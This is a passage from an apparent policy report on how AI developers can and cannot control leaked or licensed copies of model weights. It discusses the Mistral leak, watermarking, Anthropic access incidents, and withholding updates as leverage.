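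Mistral may have had a good contract with its customer, but it could not bind the other people who downloaded the file. Even if the customer had erased its copy the next morning and signed a truthful certificate saying so, those people would still have had theirs. Mensch apparently didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the file, and left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

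The leaked file was also a compressed version, and another user soon converted it back to a less compact format, so neither file's fingerprint would have matched the original's. Mistral had put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in the version it gave out. A watermark does not stop anyone from running the model, but a developer that gives each customer a different one can work out whose copy leaked, which may make employees more careful. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had traced the leak that way.

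Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 may look similar, but neither involved weights. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies and was investigating whether the group had got in through a supplier's systems. Anthropic could end that kind of access by closing accounts, but it could not cut off a leaked copy of the weights that way.

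OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the other incident. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. Encrypting the weights would not have prevented the extraction, because the companies used Claude's answers. Separately, Anthropic mistakenly published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code.

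### Withholding the next model

A developer that cannot stop an old copy from running can still refuse to supply new copies, updates and technical support. Google's air-gapped terms, for example, require a customer that operates the system itself to install each new software release within 30 days of Google's notice. Google can end maintenance with a year's notice, or require an upgrade sooner to deal with a serious security risk. A customer that stays on an unsupported version loses Google's promise to cover certain copyright and patent claims. The old version will still run, but keeping it becomes riskier and more expensive.

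How much pressure this creates depends on how fast the old copy loses value. The leaked Mistral model lost little value in its first months. According to Mensch, its main training finished the day Mistral released Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Four months later, The Decoder reported early tests in which the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open model, in most cases. Older models also keep their customers after newer ones arrive. Anthropic's list for Mantle includes Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

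A copy loses most of its commercial advantage when its holder can get something equally good elsewhere. If free models are nine months behind a copy when the holder receives it, and keep improving at the same pace, the advantage lasts about nine months. The holder may keep using the copy longer because replacing it takes work, as the Pentagon found with Claude. In the meantime, the developer's threat to withhold its next model is strongest against a holder that depends on a single developer, and much weaker against Google or Microsoft, which have their own models.

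The developer may also have promised to keep supplying new models. Anthropic has a long-term commitment to offer its models on Bedrock, so it could breach its contract if it withheld the next Claude to make AWS delete an old one. AWS could then claim damages and still keep the old model.

The fall in a copy's commercial value does much less to ease safety concerns than commercial ones. A model that can help someone plan a cyberattack can still do so after better models appear. Defenders may have fixed some of the weaknesses it would exploit, but new tools may also have made it more capable. A holder might therefore lose interest in a copy and stop guarding it carefully while it is still dangerous.
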